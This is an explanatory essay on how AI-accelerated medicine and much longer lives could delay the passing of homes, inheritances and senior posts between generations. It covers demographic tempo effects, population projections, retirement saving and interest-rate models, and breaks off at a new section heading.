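# Much longer lives and scarce assets: how AI-driven longevity could divide land, housing, inheritance and office between generations

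## How much longer could people live, and how soon?

Houses, family savings and senior posts pass to younger people largely because older people die or retire. If artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up medicine enough to lengthen adult life by decades, these handovers will come later. The delay matters little for most goods, because firms can make more of them. It matters for fixed scarce assets, which are valued things whose supply grows very slowly or not at all when their price rises. Land is the clearest example, and others include a good location or a seat on a court, which one person can have only while another does not.

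A widow owns a house near the centre of a large city and runs a hospital department. She had her daughter at 28, and the daughter had a son at 30. If the widow dies at 82, the daughter inherits the house at 54, when the grandson is 24. If she dies at 112, the daughter is 84 and the grandson is 54, the age at which his mother would have inherited under the old death rates. By then the daughter has spent her whole working life paying for somewhere else to live. A younger doctor may also have waited for the hospital post, because a woman who expects to be healthy at 90 has less reason to retire at 67. The medicine has also given the family thirty more years with her.

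### Why curing diseases adds less than slowing ageing

Life expectancy, measured from birth unless stated otherwise, is how long a newborn would live on average if this year's death rate at each age never changed. It is typically about 82 in a rich country, but babies born today will live longer on average if medicine improves. Healthspan is the number of years a person is healthy enough to work and live independently. A treatment that keeps frail people alive raises life expectancy but not healthspan. The difference matters a lot for housing and office, because frail people tend to give up their homes and posts.

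From about the age of 30, a person's risk of dying within the year doubles roughly every eight years, so it is about 32 times as high at 70 and 128 times as high at 86. Halving the death rate at every age would give each person the risk of somebody eight years younger, and so add about eight years to life expectancy. If a disease causes a share *s* of deaths at every age, curing it adds about 8 × log₂(1/(1 − *s*)) years. Cancer causes between a fifth and a quarter of deaths in rich countries, so a complete cure would add about three years. The gain is small because the people saved would still be old, and most would soon die of something else. The formula is rough, because no disease causes exactly the same share of deaths at every age, and because a person saved from one illness may be frailer than average.

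Slowing ageing has a much larger effect because it lengthens the doubling time itself. If the risk of death doubled every fourteen years from the age of thirty, instead of every eight, the same calculation would give a life expectancy of about 111 instead of 82. With a doubling time of twenty-four years, it would be about 150. If doctors cured diseases but the body kept ageing at its present pace, they would have to cut death rates at every age by a factor of about 360 to reach 150.

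### The argument for large gains

The best-known argument that AI could bring such gains comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He defines "powerful AI" as a system that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He then asks how much such a system could speed up biology, given that cells and animals take time to grow and good data are scarce.

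Amodei estimated that roughly one major discovery a year, often a tool such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggested to him that talent is the bottleneck. He pointed out that biologists had known of the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so a large enough workforce could pursue them all at once. He guessed that powerful AI would make them at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He doubted that it could fit a century into a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

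The doubled lifespan is an extrapolation from the twentieth century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75. On that trend, a "compressed 21st" century might double it again, to 150. He added that some drugs already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent, and that some turtles live for 200 years.

This is the weakest step in the essay. Life expectancy rose in the last century mostly because fewer children died, as Amodei acknowledged. Saving a child from an infection adds perhaps seventy years of life, while saving an eighty-year-old from a heart attack adds fewer than ten, so the old trend is a poor guide to what medicine can do for adults. The drugs that lengthen rats' lives are better evidence because they seem to act on ageing itself, but they may do much less for humans, who already live about eighty years, than for rats, which live about three.

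Amodei has repeated the forecast several times, but its content has changed. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he still spoke of a doubled lifespan, possibly within five to ten years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. In August 2026 he wrote that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, as The News International's *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026) reported. In November 2026, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, he named cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quoted him as calling them "relics of the past" in less than a decade. The 2024 essay had counted the years only from the arrival of powerful AI, as Elias Mercer pointed out in EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less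 Intractable* (2026). The quoted remark to investors has no such condition, perhaps because Amodei thinks that period has already begun.

If he is right about all four diseases, eliminating them would prevent the causes of perhaps half of all deaths in rich countries. By the rule of thumb, that would add about eight years and bring life expectancy to around 90. This would be an enormous gain for the sick, but getting the widow to 112 would take a treatment that slows ageing.

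### Slowing gains and slow trials

Jay Olshansky, who has studied life expectancy for decades, expects much smaller gains. In 1990 he and his co-authors predicted that gains would slow early in the new century, as he told TIME (2024). *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Olshansky, Willcox, Demetrius and colleagues, 2024) examined the world's longest-lived populations and found that life expectancy had risen more slowly since 1990. Only South Korea and Hong Kong had a period of rapid gains, and it did not last.

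Between 1990 and 2019 the average length of life in these countries rose but the maximum did not, as William Mair, a professor of molecular metabolism, explained in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). Deaths bunched into a narrower range of ages, with people "crowding closer to the limit", in the words of Peter Attia MD's *Lifespan extension*. *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, in the German sports-medicine journal sportärztezeitung, reports that Olshansky and his co-authors concluded that no more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100. If life expectancy were 112, most people would live past 100.

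The two forecasts contradict each other less than they seem to. Olshansky and his co-authors consider radical life extension implausible this century unless medicine can markedly slow biological ageing, which Amodei expects it to do. The figures for 1990 to 2019 come from a period in which doctors treated diseases one by one and had nothing that slowed ageing, so they are strong evidence about what more of the same medicine would achieve but little evidence about what a new kind of drug could do. But nobody has yet shown that any treatment slows ageing in people, and the burden of proof lies with those who expect one.

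A drug that works must still pass human trials. MIT Technology Review objected in December 2026 that these typically take seven years and that no algorithm can skip them, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The magazine also noted that Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug-design offshoot, had raised $5 billion in November but had not yet begun a human trial. Constantin reported that Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, called Amodei's ten-year schedule impossible. Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, told the magazine that the company already uses AI "for everything", but he described the effect as gradual. He hopes to double the number of promising drugs that Pfizer can successfully test in late-stage studies.

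Amodei had already argued that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit of a few months. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months because their effect was so large. He thought a drug that works very well could realistically go from start to finish in about a year.

He has a point about strong drugs given to old people. In a trial with two groups of 2,000 people around seventy, and a yearly risk of death of 2 per cent, a drug that halved the risk would leave about 60 deaths after three years, against 120 in the untreated group. That difference is too large to put down to chance. But if people had to start a drug at forty to benefit at eighty, researchers would wait decades for the deaths, however clever the system that designed the molecule. Amodei saw this difficulty too, and guessed that the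 most important thing missing is a reliable biological marker of ageing, a measurement that would show within months whether a treatment is working. Researchers would need to check such a marker against real lifespans.

The seven years needed for each round of testing are therefore a strong reason to doubt that everything will be cured within a decade, but a much weaker reason to doubt large gains over forty years, which is enough time for five consecutive rounds.

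### A first attempt to make cells younger

The treatment that comes nearest to reversing ageing in people is an injection into the eye. It builds on work by Shinya Yamanaka, who won a Nobel Prize in 2012 for using four genes to return adult cells to an embryo-like state. A cell that goes all the way back loses its specialised type, which would be disastrous inside a living organ. Partial reprogramming aims to stop the process early, so that an old nerve cell becomes a younger nerve cell.

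In June 2026, *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reported that doctors had given such a therapy to a person for the first time. The therapy, ER-100, comes from the American company Life Biosciences and aims to restore failing cells in the optic nerve. A harmless virus carries the genes into one eye, and the patient then takes doxycycline, an antibiotic that switches the genes on, every day for eight weeks. The genes should switch off when the patient stops taking it.

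The company's researchers presented their first results in October. Park's *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (2026) reported that the treatment appeared safe in three people with glaucoma and that two of them showed early signs of better vision. According to DeepTech's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026), all three received the lowest dose, and the results date from day 56, about when the course of doxycycline ends. Nobody yet knows whether the improvement lasts without doxycycline.

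Three patients are too few to establish a benefit, particularly in glaucoma, where a patient's vision test scores can vary between visits. The trial will enrol up to 18 people and follow them for up to five years, according to the trial record, Veeva's *Evaluating ER-100 for Safety in People with Glaucoma*. Even complete success would not lengthen anyone's life, because a failing optic nerve is not fatal. But it would show that doctors can make some human cells work as if they were younger without obvious harm, which must be shown before they try the same in the heart or the brain.

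### Three illustrations

The evidence does not support a single forecast. Three invented cases mark out the range, and none of them is a prediction.

| | Average age at death | Time taken | Gain per decade | Fall in death rates needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow case | from 82 to 92 | fifty years | 2 years | about 58% at every age |
| Fast case | from 82 to 112, in good health | forty years | 7.5 years | about 93% at every age |
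| No-ageing case | no typical age | left open | not applicable | none at thirty, over 99% at 86 |

Life expectancy in the longest-lived countries has risen by roughly two to two and a half years a decade since the mid-nineteenth century. In the slow case, it keeps rising at about two years a decade, which requires no breakthrough. If Olshansky and his colleagues are right that this rise has slowed, even the slow case is slightly optimistic.

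In the fast case, lifespans lengthen at more than three times the historical pace, which almost certainly requires a treatment that slows ageing. That is still far slower than in Amodei's essay, where lifespans double within a decade of powerful AI.

In the no-ageing case, adults of every age die at about the rate of a thirty-year-old, roughly one in a thousand a year. Accidents, violence and the illnesses of young adults would still kill people, but about 905 of every thousand adults would be alive a century later. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, described something similar in November 2026 when he said that AI could eventually make death a choice, as Rob Thubron reported in TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). No existing treatment comes close to achieving this. The case is useful because it shows what happens to property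 and office when the people who hold them rarely die.

In each case, death rates take decades to fall from today's level to the new, lower one. During this transition, unlike afterwards, deaths become rarer for a time, even if everybody dies in the end. The transition also affects cohorts (people born in the same year or span of years) differently. In the fast case, a person who is 80 today will probably die before most of the improvement arrives, while a person who is 40 today will be 80 when it is complete. The widow who reaches 112 is therefore likely to be in middle age or younger today, and may not own the house yet.

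Economists study such changes with an overlapping-generations model, in which people of different ages live at the same time, saving when young and spending or selling assets when old. The simplest version has only two ages, and the young buy houses from the old. The price settles where the number of houses the young want to buy equals the number the old are willing to sell. Longer lives affect both numbers, because the young have a longer old age to save for and the old have more years in which to keep what they own.

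## How many people would there be, and how many would die each year?

If births stay constant and there is no migration, a country's population settles at the number of births a year times life expectancy. With 100,000 births a year and a life expectancy of 82, that is 8.2 million people, as many as were born in the last 82 years. The same number of births would sustain 9.2 million people (12 per cent more) if life expectancy were 92, and 11.2 million (37 per cent more) if it were 112.

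Once the population is steady, 100,000 people die each year in all three versions of the country, because deaths must then equal births. Longer lives reduce the yearly number of deaths only while lifespans are still increasing.

### Deaths during the transition

The reduction in deaths is easiest to see if everyone dies at exactly the average age. The people who die in 2026 at 82 were born in 1944. In the fast case, the average age at death reaches 112 in 2066, so the people who die that year were born in 1954. The people who die over those forty years were therefore born within a span of only ten years. That is 1 million deaths instead of 4 million, or 25,000 a year instead of 100,000. In the slow case, the people who die in 2076 at 92 were born in 1984, so people born over forty years die over fifty years, or 80,000 a year.

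If the average age at death rises by *r* years per calendar year, the number of deaths each year is (1 − *r*) × *B*. In the slow case *r* is 0.2, so deaths are 20 per cent lower for fifty years. In the fast case *r* is 0.75, so they are 75 per cent lower for forty years. When the average stops rising, deaths return to 100,000 a year.

Bongaarts and Feeney (2003), in *Estimating mean lifetime*, derived the same formula. Demographers call this a tempo effect, a change in the yearly number of births, marriages or deaths that happens because people reach the event earlier or later. Bongaarts and Feeney illustrated it with an imaginary pill that adds three months to the life of anyone who takes it. If everybody takes it on 1 January, nobody dies until April, and deaths that year fall by 25 per cent. The next year, the number of deaths returns to normal, but everybody dies three months older.

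The formula assumes that the whole pattern of deaths moves to older ages without changing shape. Bongaarts and Feeney tested this on women over thirty in France, Sweden and the United States between 1980 and 1995, and it held closely. The shift was 3.4 years in France, 2.4 in Sweden and 2.1 in the United States. The French shift averaged 0.23 years per calendar year over those fifteen years, slightly faster than the slow case. Nobody has observed anything like the fast case, and a new kind of drug could easily change the shape of the pattern.

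A population without migration grows by births minus deaths. If births don't change and the country ends up with 3 million more people than it otherwise would have, then 3 million fewer people must have died along the way. The shape affects only when that reduction in deaths happens.

The final population therefore depends on how many years of life are gained, while the fall in deaths along the way depends on how quickly they are gained. If the same thirty years arrived over 120 years instead of forty, the country would still reach 11.2 million people, but deaths would fall by only a quarter in the meantime. If the average age at death rose by a full year every year, deaths from old age would stop until the rise slowed. Amodei's scenario, in which lifespan doubles within a decade, would be much faster still.

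Real countries do not start with constant births. Statistics Sweden's *The future population of Sweden 2025-2070* (2025) forecasts more deaths in the coming years because the number of elderly people is growing. In such a country, the slow case might only cancel out this increase, so nobody would notice a drop in deaths, but in the fast case the drop would be obvious.

Published life expectancy would be a poor guide during a fast transition, because death rates are temporarily low while deaths are being put off. A 75 per cent fall in death rates would lift the published figure from 82 to about 98 almost at once, by the rule that each halving adds eight years. The figure would reach about 128 near the end of the transition and then drop to 112, although nobody's health had worsened. Demographers disagree about whether to call this a distortion, and Rodríguez (2006) wrote that the idea had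 caused "quite a stir". Vaupel, in *Lifesaving, lifetimes and lifetables*, noted that some scholars find the correction formulas problematic, but defended the basic point that the two measures differ when death rates are changing. This dispute over how to measure length of life does not affect the count of deaths.

In the no-ageing case, the population would keep growing for centuries. If ageing stopped at once, about 6,400 of the country's 6.4 million adults would die each year, against 100,000 births. The population would double in about ninety years, and annual deaths would take more than six centuries to climb back to half the number of births.

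### Fewer than two children per woman

For births to stay constant, women must have about 2.1 children each on average, and many countries are well below that. Suppose fertility in the imaginary country drops to 1.5 today and stays there, and women have their children at thirty on average. Each generation is then about 71 per cent as large as the one before. Births fall to about 71,000 a year for the next thirty years, 51,000 for the thirty after that, and then 36,000.

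| Population in millions, at 1.5 children per woman | Today | In 40 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy stays at 82 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| Slow case | 8.2 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| Fast case | 8.2 | 9.9 | 6.2 |

In the slow case the population still shrinks. In the fast case it grows by a fifth, peaks as the transition ends, and then falls quickly, because 100,000 people are again dying each year and only half as many are being born. Low fertility barely changes the number of deaths during the transition, since nearly everybody who would die in those forty years is already alive, but it does reduce the number of young people waiting for what the dead leave behind.

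Even if nobody ever died, this population could never pass 15.7 million, because each generation of children would be smaller than the last and all future births would total about 7.5 million. This assumes that women still have children at the usual ages and do not have more because they live longer.

Over a few decades, though, death rates can matter more than births. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* compared two hypothetical changes by 2050: giving every country Japan's death rates, or immediately raising fertility to the level that replaces each generation. The United Nations expects Bulgaria's population to shrink from 6.9 million in 2021 to about 5.5 million in 2050. It would be 6.3 million with Japan's death rates and 5.9 million with replacement fertility. In at least 28 countries and territories, lower death rates limited the decline more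 than higher fertility did. Over a century, higher fertility has the larger effect because the extra children have children of their own.

### Projections for Sweden and the world

In 2010, the demographers Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova published the best-known projections of a society without ageing. They chose Sweden because its records are detailed and accurate, as they explained in *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova* (2018). They started with the roughly nine million Swedes of 2005 and projected the population forward by age group, subtracting deaths and adding births. They kept fertility at its 2005 level, according to their conference summary, reproduced in *Demographic consequences of defeating ageing* (2010).

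More's *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer* reports projections of Sweden's population over the hundred years to 2105. Without any new treatment, the population would fall by a third, to about six million. It would grow by 22 per cent if everybody stopped ageing at 60, and by the same amount if death rates instead fell after 60 to those of a ten-year-old. If that rejuvenation began at 40, the population would grow by 47 per cent. If only a tenth of Swedes stopped ageing, it would shrink by 28 per cent, or by 13.5 per cent if another 1 per cent joined them each year.

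Gavrilov and Gavrilova concluded that population responds surprisingly slowly to even a dramatic lengthening of life. They attributed this to fertility below two children per woman, which caps growth. Their conclusion is a sound answer to fears of a population explosion, but the 22 per cent understates the treatment's effect. About eleven million Swedes would be alive in 2105, over 80 per cent more than the six million expected without the treatment. Most of the extra people would be old, and they would fill space that a shrinking population would otherwise have left empty.

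Migration can outweigh births and deaths in a single country for decades, though not for the world as a whole. Sweden had about 10.6 million people in October 2024, and one in five residents was born abroad, according to *The healthcare system in Sweden*. Statistics Sweden expects the population to keep growing, though more slowly, even though fertility in 2024 was the lowest on record there.

In *Opportunities and challenges of a world with negligible senescence*, Hughes, Kuhn and colleagues (2015) used International Futures, a forecasting system that links population to health, energy and the economy, to model the whole world. According to *A World Without Aging*, a video from the longevity site Lifespan.io, they assumed that treatments would become available in 2020 and spread evenly across the world over twenty years. They also assumed that deaths from almost every cause except mental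 illness would fall nearly to zero, and that people could have children at any age.

In the base case, the world has 10.1 billion people in 2100. With the treatments, it has 14.8 billion if fertility drifts down to 1.9 children per woman, 11.6 billion if it falls to one, and nearly 20 billion if it rises to three. A difference of one child per woman changes the total by billions, much as nearly abolishing ageing does. The starting date has passed without any such treatment, and an equal roll-out worldwide was never likely, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing assumptions.

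Kuruc and Manley, in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, considered a smaller change, a treatment that delays ageing by twenty years. They estimated that it would eventually increase the population by about 25 per cent, which matches the constant-births formula for a rise in life expectancy from 80 to 100. If everybody took it from 2050, world population would peak in about 2100 instead of 2086, a delay of only about 14 years. The full effect would take decades to appear because the largest cohorts, born in the 2010s, would still be in early middle age in 2050. Kuruc and Manley welcome the larger population because they expect the extra people to produce more ideas and share the cost of things like roads.

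### More generations, and older adults

If each generation has its children at thirty, the average number of living generations in a family is life expectancy divided by thirty. With a life expectancy of 82, the average is 2.7, so a family usually has three living generations and sometimes two. At 112 it is 3.7, so there are usually four. When the widow dies at 112, she may have a great-grandchild of 24, which makes four generations of adults. Waiting until 35 to have children would offset part of this increase, lowering the average at 112 to 3.2.

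The table gives the ages of adults (people over 18) once each transition is over, if births are constant and the risk of dying still doubles every eight years.

| Life expectancy | Adults over 65 | Adults over 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 82 (today) | 29% | 11% |
| 92 (slow case) | 37% | 19% |
| 112 (fast case) | 50% | 34% |

Low fertility raises these shares. With 1.5 children per woman, more than 60 per cent of adults in the fast case would be over 65 after a century.

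Whether such a country is "old" depends on how age is measured. *Faster Increases in Human Life Expectancy Could Lead to Slower Population Aging* compared projections for Germany to 2050, in which faster gains in life expectancy raised the share of people over 65 but lowered the share with fewer than fifteen years left to live. In the imaginary country, shifting the pattern of deaths by thirty years leaves the number of people near the end of life unchanged while the population around them grows by 37 per cent, so their share falls. Years left to live are the better measure for the cost of care. Age still matters for access to homes and posts, because a healthy 90-year-old occupies a house just as a frail one does and is less likely to leave it.

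### Treatments for the old and treatments for the young

The fast case uses optimistic assumptions about people who are already old. Somebody aged 80 today would die at 88, six years later than otherwise, but somebody aged 72 would live to 112 and gain the full thirty years. The widow could therefore be 72 today. For somebody that old to gain thirty years, a treatment would have to rejuvenate people in their seventies, eighties and nineties.

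Other treatments might only prevent damage, which wouldn't help people whose bodies have already aged. Suppose that a drug adds thirty years of life, but only for people who start taking it by the age of 40. Everybody older dies when they would have without the drug. The first people to benefit are 40 today and would have died in 42 years, so for 42 years the drug has almost no effect on the number of deaths. Feeney's *Increments to life and mortality tempo* (2006) extended the example of the imaginary pill to gains that differ by age and date, as the gains from this drug would.

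| Type of treatment | Deaths a year before the return to 100,000 | Total deaths postponed |
|---|---|---|
| Works at any age and improves gradually (fast case) | 25,000 for forty years | 3 million |
| Works at any age and arrives all at once | almost none for thirty years | 3 million |
| Works only if started by 40 and arrives all at once | 100,000 for 42 years, then almost none for thirty | 3 million |

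These figures are again calculated as if everybody died at the average age. In reality people die at ages spread over several decades, so deaths in the last row would fall and recover gradually, and would not come so close to zero.

Which cohorts have to wait depends on the type of treatment. If it works on the old, homes and estates stop changing hands almost immediately, and people now in middle age are the first to go without. If it works only on those who start young, today's middle-aged inherit at the usual time and then keep what they have for thirty extra years, at the expense of people who are now children or not yet born. In that second case, governments would also have four decades' warning.

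A treatment for the old is likely to come first, if either comes at all, because researchers could test it in a few years instead of decades. It would also give less warning than the other.

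## Would AI and longer lives favour those who own assets over those who earn wages?

Someone who retires at 65 and dies at 82 has to live on savings and pensions for 17 years. In the fast case, it would be 47 years. Most people prepare by saving while they work and spending the money afterwards, which economists call life-cycle saving. If everybody expects a longer retirement, they save more. More money then goes into the same assets, so the real interest rate (the yearly return on saving after inflation) falls. AI raises the rate, because firms must offer savers a higher return to get money for data centres and robots.

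A high return favours people who already have savings to live on, while a low return makes assets more expensive for people who have yet to buy any.

### Saving for 17 years or for 47

Suppose a worker starts at 25, earns the same wage every year, gets no state pension, and wants to spend the same amount each year before and after retiring. If savings earn no interest, someone who works for *W* years and is retired for *R* years must save a share *R*/(*W* + *R*) of each year's wage, because *W* years of wages must pay for *W* + *R* years of spending. For a worker who retires at 65, that share is 17/57, or 30 per cent, if they die at 82, and 47/87, or 54 per cent, if they die at 112. Interest lowers these shares.

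| Retires at | Dies at | Years retired | Share of wage saved at 0% interest | At 2% | At 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 82 | 17 | 30% | 19% | 11% |
| 65 | 112 | 47 | 54% | 33% | 18% |
| 80 | 112 | 32 | 37% | 19% | 9% |
| 86 | 112 | 26 | 30% | 15% | 6% |

At 2 per cent interest, a worker with thirty extra years of retirement must save 33 per cent of their wage instead of 19 per cent. Working until 80 brings the figure back to 19 per cent and still leaves the worker with nearly twice as many years of retirement as before.

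Even so, people would hold more wealth than today, and the interest rate depends on how much they want to hold in total. With no interest and a steady population, each person's savings rise in a straight line to *R* years of spending at the start of an *R*-year retirement, then fall in a straight line to zero. The average adult holds half the peak, so the country's wealth is *R*/2 times its yearly wage bill. That is 8.5 times for 17 years of retirement and 23.5 times for 47. If people work until 86, it is still 13 times. It returns to 8.5 only if they work until 95, which keeps retirement at 17 years.

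So far, people have mostly not worked longer. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, a study of the long-run interest rate in advanced economies, found that the effective retirement age stayed broadly stable while life expectancy rose. The expected length of retirement grew from about five years to nearly twenty over a century. A gain of thirty healthy years would put much more pressure on people to work longer, since few could save a third of their wages to fund a longer retirement.

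State pensions weaken the link between longer lives and interest rates. Where workers' contributions go straight to today's pensioners, people don't have to buy assets to provide for old age. But longer retirements mean workers have to contribute more.

### What ageing has done to wealth and interest rates

Some of the best evidence comes from Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues, in *Demographics, Wealth, and Global Imbalances in the Twenty-First Century*. They held average wealth and earnings at each age fixed and changed only the number of people of each age. Because older people own more and earn less, wealth rises relative to income as a country ages. Their 2020 draft, which covered 25 countries, put the increase over the rest of the century at between 82 per cent of a year's GDP in Japan and 310 per cent in India. They expect this to lower the return on wealth, and the conclusion held in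 a more detailed model where saving, bequests and taxes respond to ageing.

*The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand* (Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the United States since 1950. Over that period, the value of assets has grown by around 300 per cent of GDP, to 637 per cent in 2024, while the average return has fallen by about two percentage points, to 4.2 per cent. A larger supply of assets alone should have raised returns, so their fall suggests that demand for assets grew faster than supply. Ageing was one cause of the growth in demand, along with rising inequality, slower productivity growth and foreign demand for American assets.

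They project that ageing will increase the demand for assets by another 220 per cent of GDP by 2100, which is about a third of today's assets. In their framework, the return changes by the proportional shift in supply minus the proportional shift in demand, divided by a measure of how strongly both respond to the return (about 28 on their estimates). The extra demand by itself would therefore lower the return by roughly one percentage point.

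Ageing also increases the supply of assets, because governments borrow to pay for pensions and health care, and savers hold the debt. Auclert and colleagues expect American spending on old-age benefits to rise from 11 per cent of GDP to nearly 20 per cent by 2100. If the government borrowed the difference, debt would grow by nearly 500 per cent of GDP. Savers would not want to hold that much at today's interest rates, so rates would rise. Avoiding this would take tax rises or spending cuts worth at least 10 per cent of GDP, or at least 6 per cent with a minimum retirement age of 75. Interest rates in an older country therefore depend partly on how its government pays for pensions.

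These projections are a good guide to the slow case. In the fast case, they probably get the direction right but the size wrong, because they hold wealth at each age fixed. They assume that a healthy 80-year-old in 2066 will have the same savings as an 80-year-old today, but the future 80-year-old would have 32 more years to pay for and might still be working.

### Do retirees spend what they have saved?

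In the 2016 American data that Auclert and colleagues used, average wealth rises quickly during working life and falls only a little in old age, whereas in the simplest model of life-cycle saving people die with nothing left. Retirees may be keeping money for medical care or their children, or because they fear outliving it. Rachel assumed that retirees spend their wealth faster than workers do. In the long-run state of his model, retirees consume 6.6 per cent of their wealth a year and workers 4.1 per cent, counting future pensions and wages as wealth.

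If retirees do sell their assets, a country with many of them should eventually save less, and interest rates might go back up. Economists who predict this add up how much each age group saves or withdraws in a year. Auclert and colleagues instead add up how much each age group owns, and argue that this gives better long-run predictions.

They have the stronger case. A retired couple with 500,000 in savings who withdraw 10,000 a year count as negative savers, but they still hold far more than a young couple who own 20,000 and add 5,000. In an economy that grows steadily, net saving equals the growth rate times the stock of wealth. In Rachel's model, growth falls from 3.9 per cent in 1970 to 1.4 per cent in 2050, while wealth rises from 3.2 to 6.2 times GDP. These figures imply that net saving falls from about 12 per cent of GDP to about 9 per cent, yet the safe interest rate still drops from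 5.3 per cent to about zero.

Longer lives would also delay any sale of assets. An 80-year-old who expects to live to 112 has as many years to provide for as a 50-year-old who expects to live to 82, and people of 50 are usually still adding to their savings.

### The pull of AI investment

Private investment in AI in the United States reached about $286 billion in 2025, according to Stanford University figures cited in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026). Firms that compete for savings on this scale push interest rates up. Faster growth also raises them, because people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now.

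Rachel estimated the effects of longer retirement and AI on interest rates in one model. He put the safe interest rate at about 0.6 per cent in 2025 and expected it to fall gradually towards zero. Longer retirement was the main reason wealth had risen from about three times GDP towards six, and each extra year of retirement lowers the interest rate slightly. In his AI scenario, productivity grows 0.75 percentage points a year faster for a decade and 0.25 points faster after that, while a slightly larger share of national income goes to capital. Together, these changes raise the safe rate by about one percentage point.

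We can't predict what would happen in the fast case from either number. The total effect could be large, but the effects in Rachel's model don't simply add together, so we can't estimate it by multiplying his slight one-year effect by thirty. His AI scenario is also milder than Amodei's forecast of a century of biological progress in a decade, and a stronger boom would raise rates further.

Wabenga Yango's study is a single-author working paper, but it compares an AI shock with a longevity shock more directly. In the model, people work in one period of life and may survive into a second, when they live on their savings. Firms use labour, ordinary physical capital and AI capital. Wabenga Yango first raised the productivity of AI capital and then, separately, the chance of surviving into retirement. Each shock had a standard deviation of 1 per cent.

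| Change from the starting level | After the AI shock | After the longevity shock |
|---|---|---|
| Return on AI capital | up 0.43% | down 0.11% |
| Return on physical capital | up | down 0.18% |
| Real interest rate | up 0.08% | down 0.2% |
| Amount of AI capital | up | up |
| Amount of physical capital | down at first, then recovers | up |
| Real wage | up 0.03% | up 0.14% |
| Fertility | up very slightly | down 0.2% |

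The directions of these effects are more informative than their sizes. AI raises the demand for capital and longevity raises the supply of savings, so they move returns in opposite directions. Wabenga Yango proved that these directions hold whatever people's preferences are. Fertility falls after the longevity shock because people work and save more for their own old age, which leaves less time for children. If that happened in the fast case, births would fall instead of staying constant, and fewer young people would follow the long-lived generations.

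Wages rise in the model, but more slowly than output. Ten per cent more AI capital raises output by 1.4 per cent and wages by 0.35 per cent, so labour's share of income falls by about 1 per cent. The share falls as long as firms can replace labour with AI fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution above 1). Wages would fall only if the elasticity were above about 3, and existing estimates for capital and labour in general are much lower. But those estimates come from older kinds of machines, and the elasticity might well be higher for AI that could do most jobs.

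The model doesn't include land, housing or a jump in lifespan like the one in the fast case. Its shocks fade over time, and the chance of surviving into retirement starts at 93 per cent, so it could rise by at most seven percentage points. Studying a shock that added decades would require a model with a longer old age.

AI investment would probably push interest rates up before longer lives pushed them down, because firms are already investing, while workers will save for a 112-year life only once they expect to live that long. Someone who expected to die at 85 but was still healthy at that age would have saved far too little.

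### Who gains at 25, at 45 and at 65

Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), used an overlapping-generations model to follow households as ageing Asian economies adopt AI. People in the model start work at 21, live to 100 at most, and have low, middle or high skills, according to 周 (2026) in *国际货币基金组织：AI能对冲老龄化，却可能让财富向老年人集中*, a report for the Chinese news site Guancha. In the model, AI includes robots as well as software and makes production depend more on capital and skilled workers.

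In the three scenarios, AI raises capital's share of national income at two, five or ten times the historical US pace. Che and colleagues consider the twofold pace fairly easy to reach and use the tenfold pace as an extreme upper limit. In the long run, AI adds between 0.5 and 1 percentage point a year to growth in Asia's advanced economies. Japan and South Korea have a particular reason to adopt AI early, because their working-age populations will shrink by 25 to 30 per cent by 2050, making workers scarce and more expensive to employ than machines.

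They then compared the total income of people aged 25, 45 and 65 with and without AI, counting wages, income from capital and pensions. Older people's incomes rose earlier and by more across the scenarios and countries. The 65-year-olds gained mainly from capital income, which rises as soon as firms begin competing for savings, while the 25- and 45-year-olds gained mainly from higher wages, which come only after firms have invested and become more productive. Faster AI widened the gap between the ages because it raised investment and therefore the return on what older people already owned.

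Skill matters as well as age. High-skilled workers gained the most from AI, while in some scenarios the wages of low- and middle-skilled workers fell for a time, as 周 reported. A low-skilled 25-year-old is therefore in the weakest position, with a falling wage and almost no savings to earn the higher return. A 65-year-old with no savings also gains little from that return. *AI Adoption and Inequality*, another IMF working paper (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), found that AI's effect on wealth inequality is particularly strong when firms can choose how much AI to adopt, because replacing highly paid work saves them so much money.

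The model of Che and colleagues caps lives at 100, so it cannot represent the fast case. The IMF's summary and 周's account both treat wealth as financial savings and leave out land and housing.

### The same people forty years later

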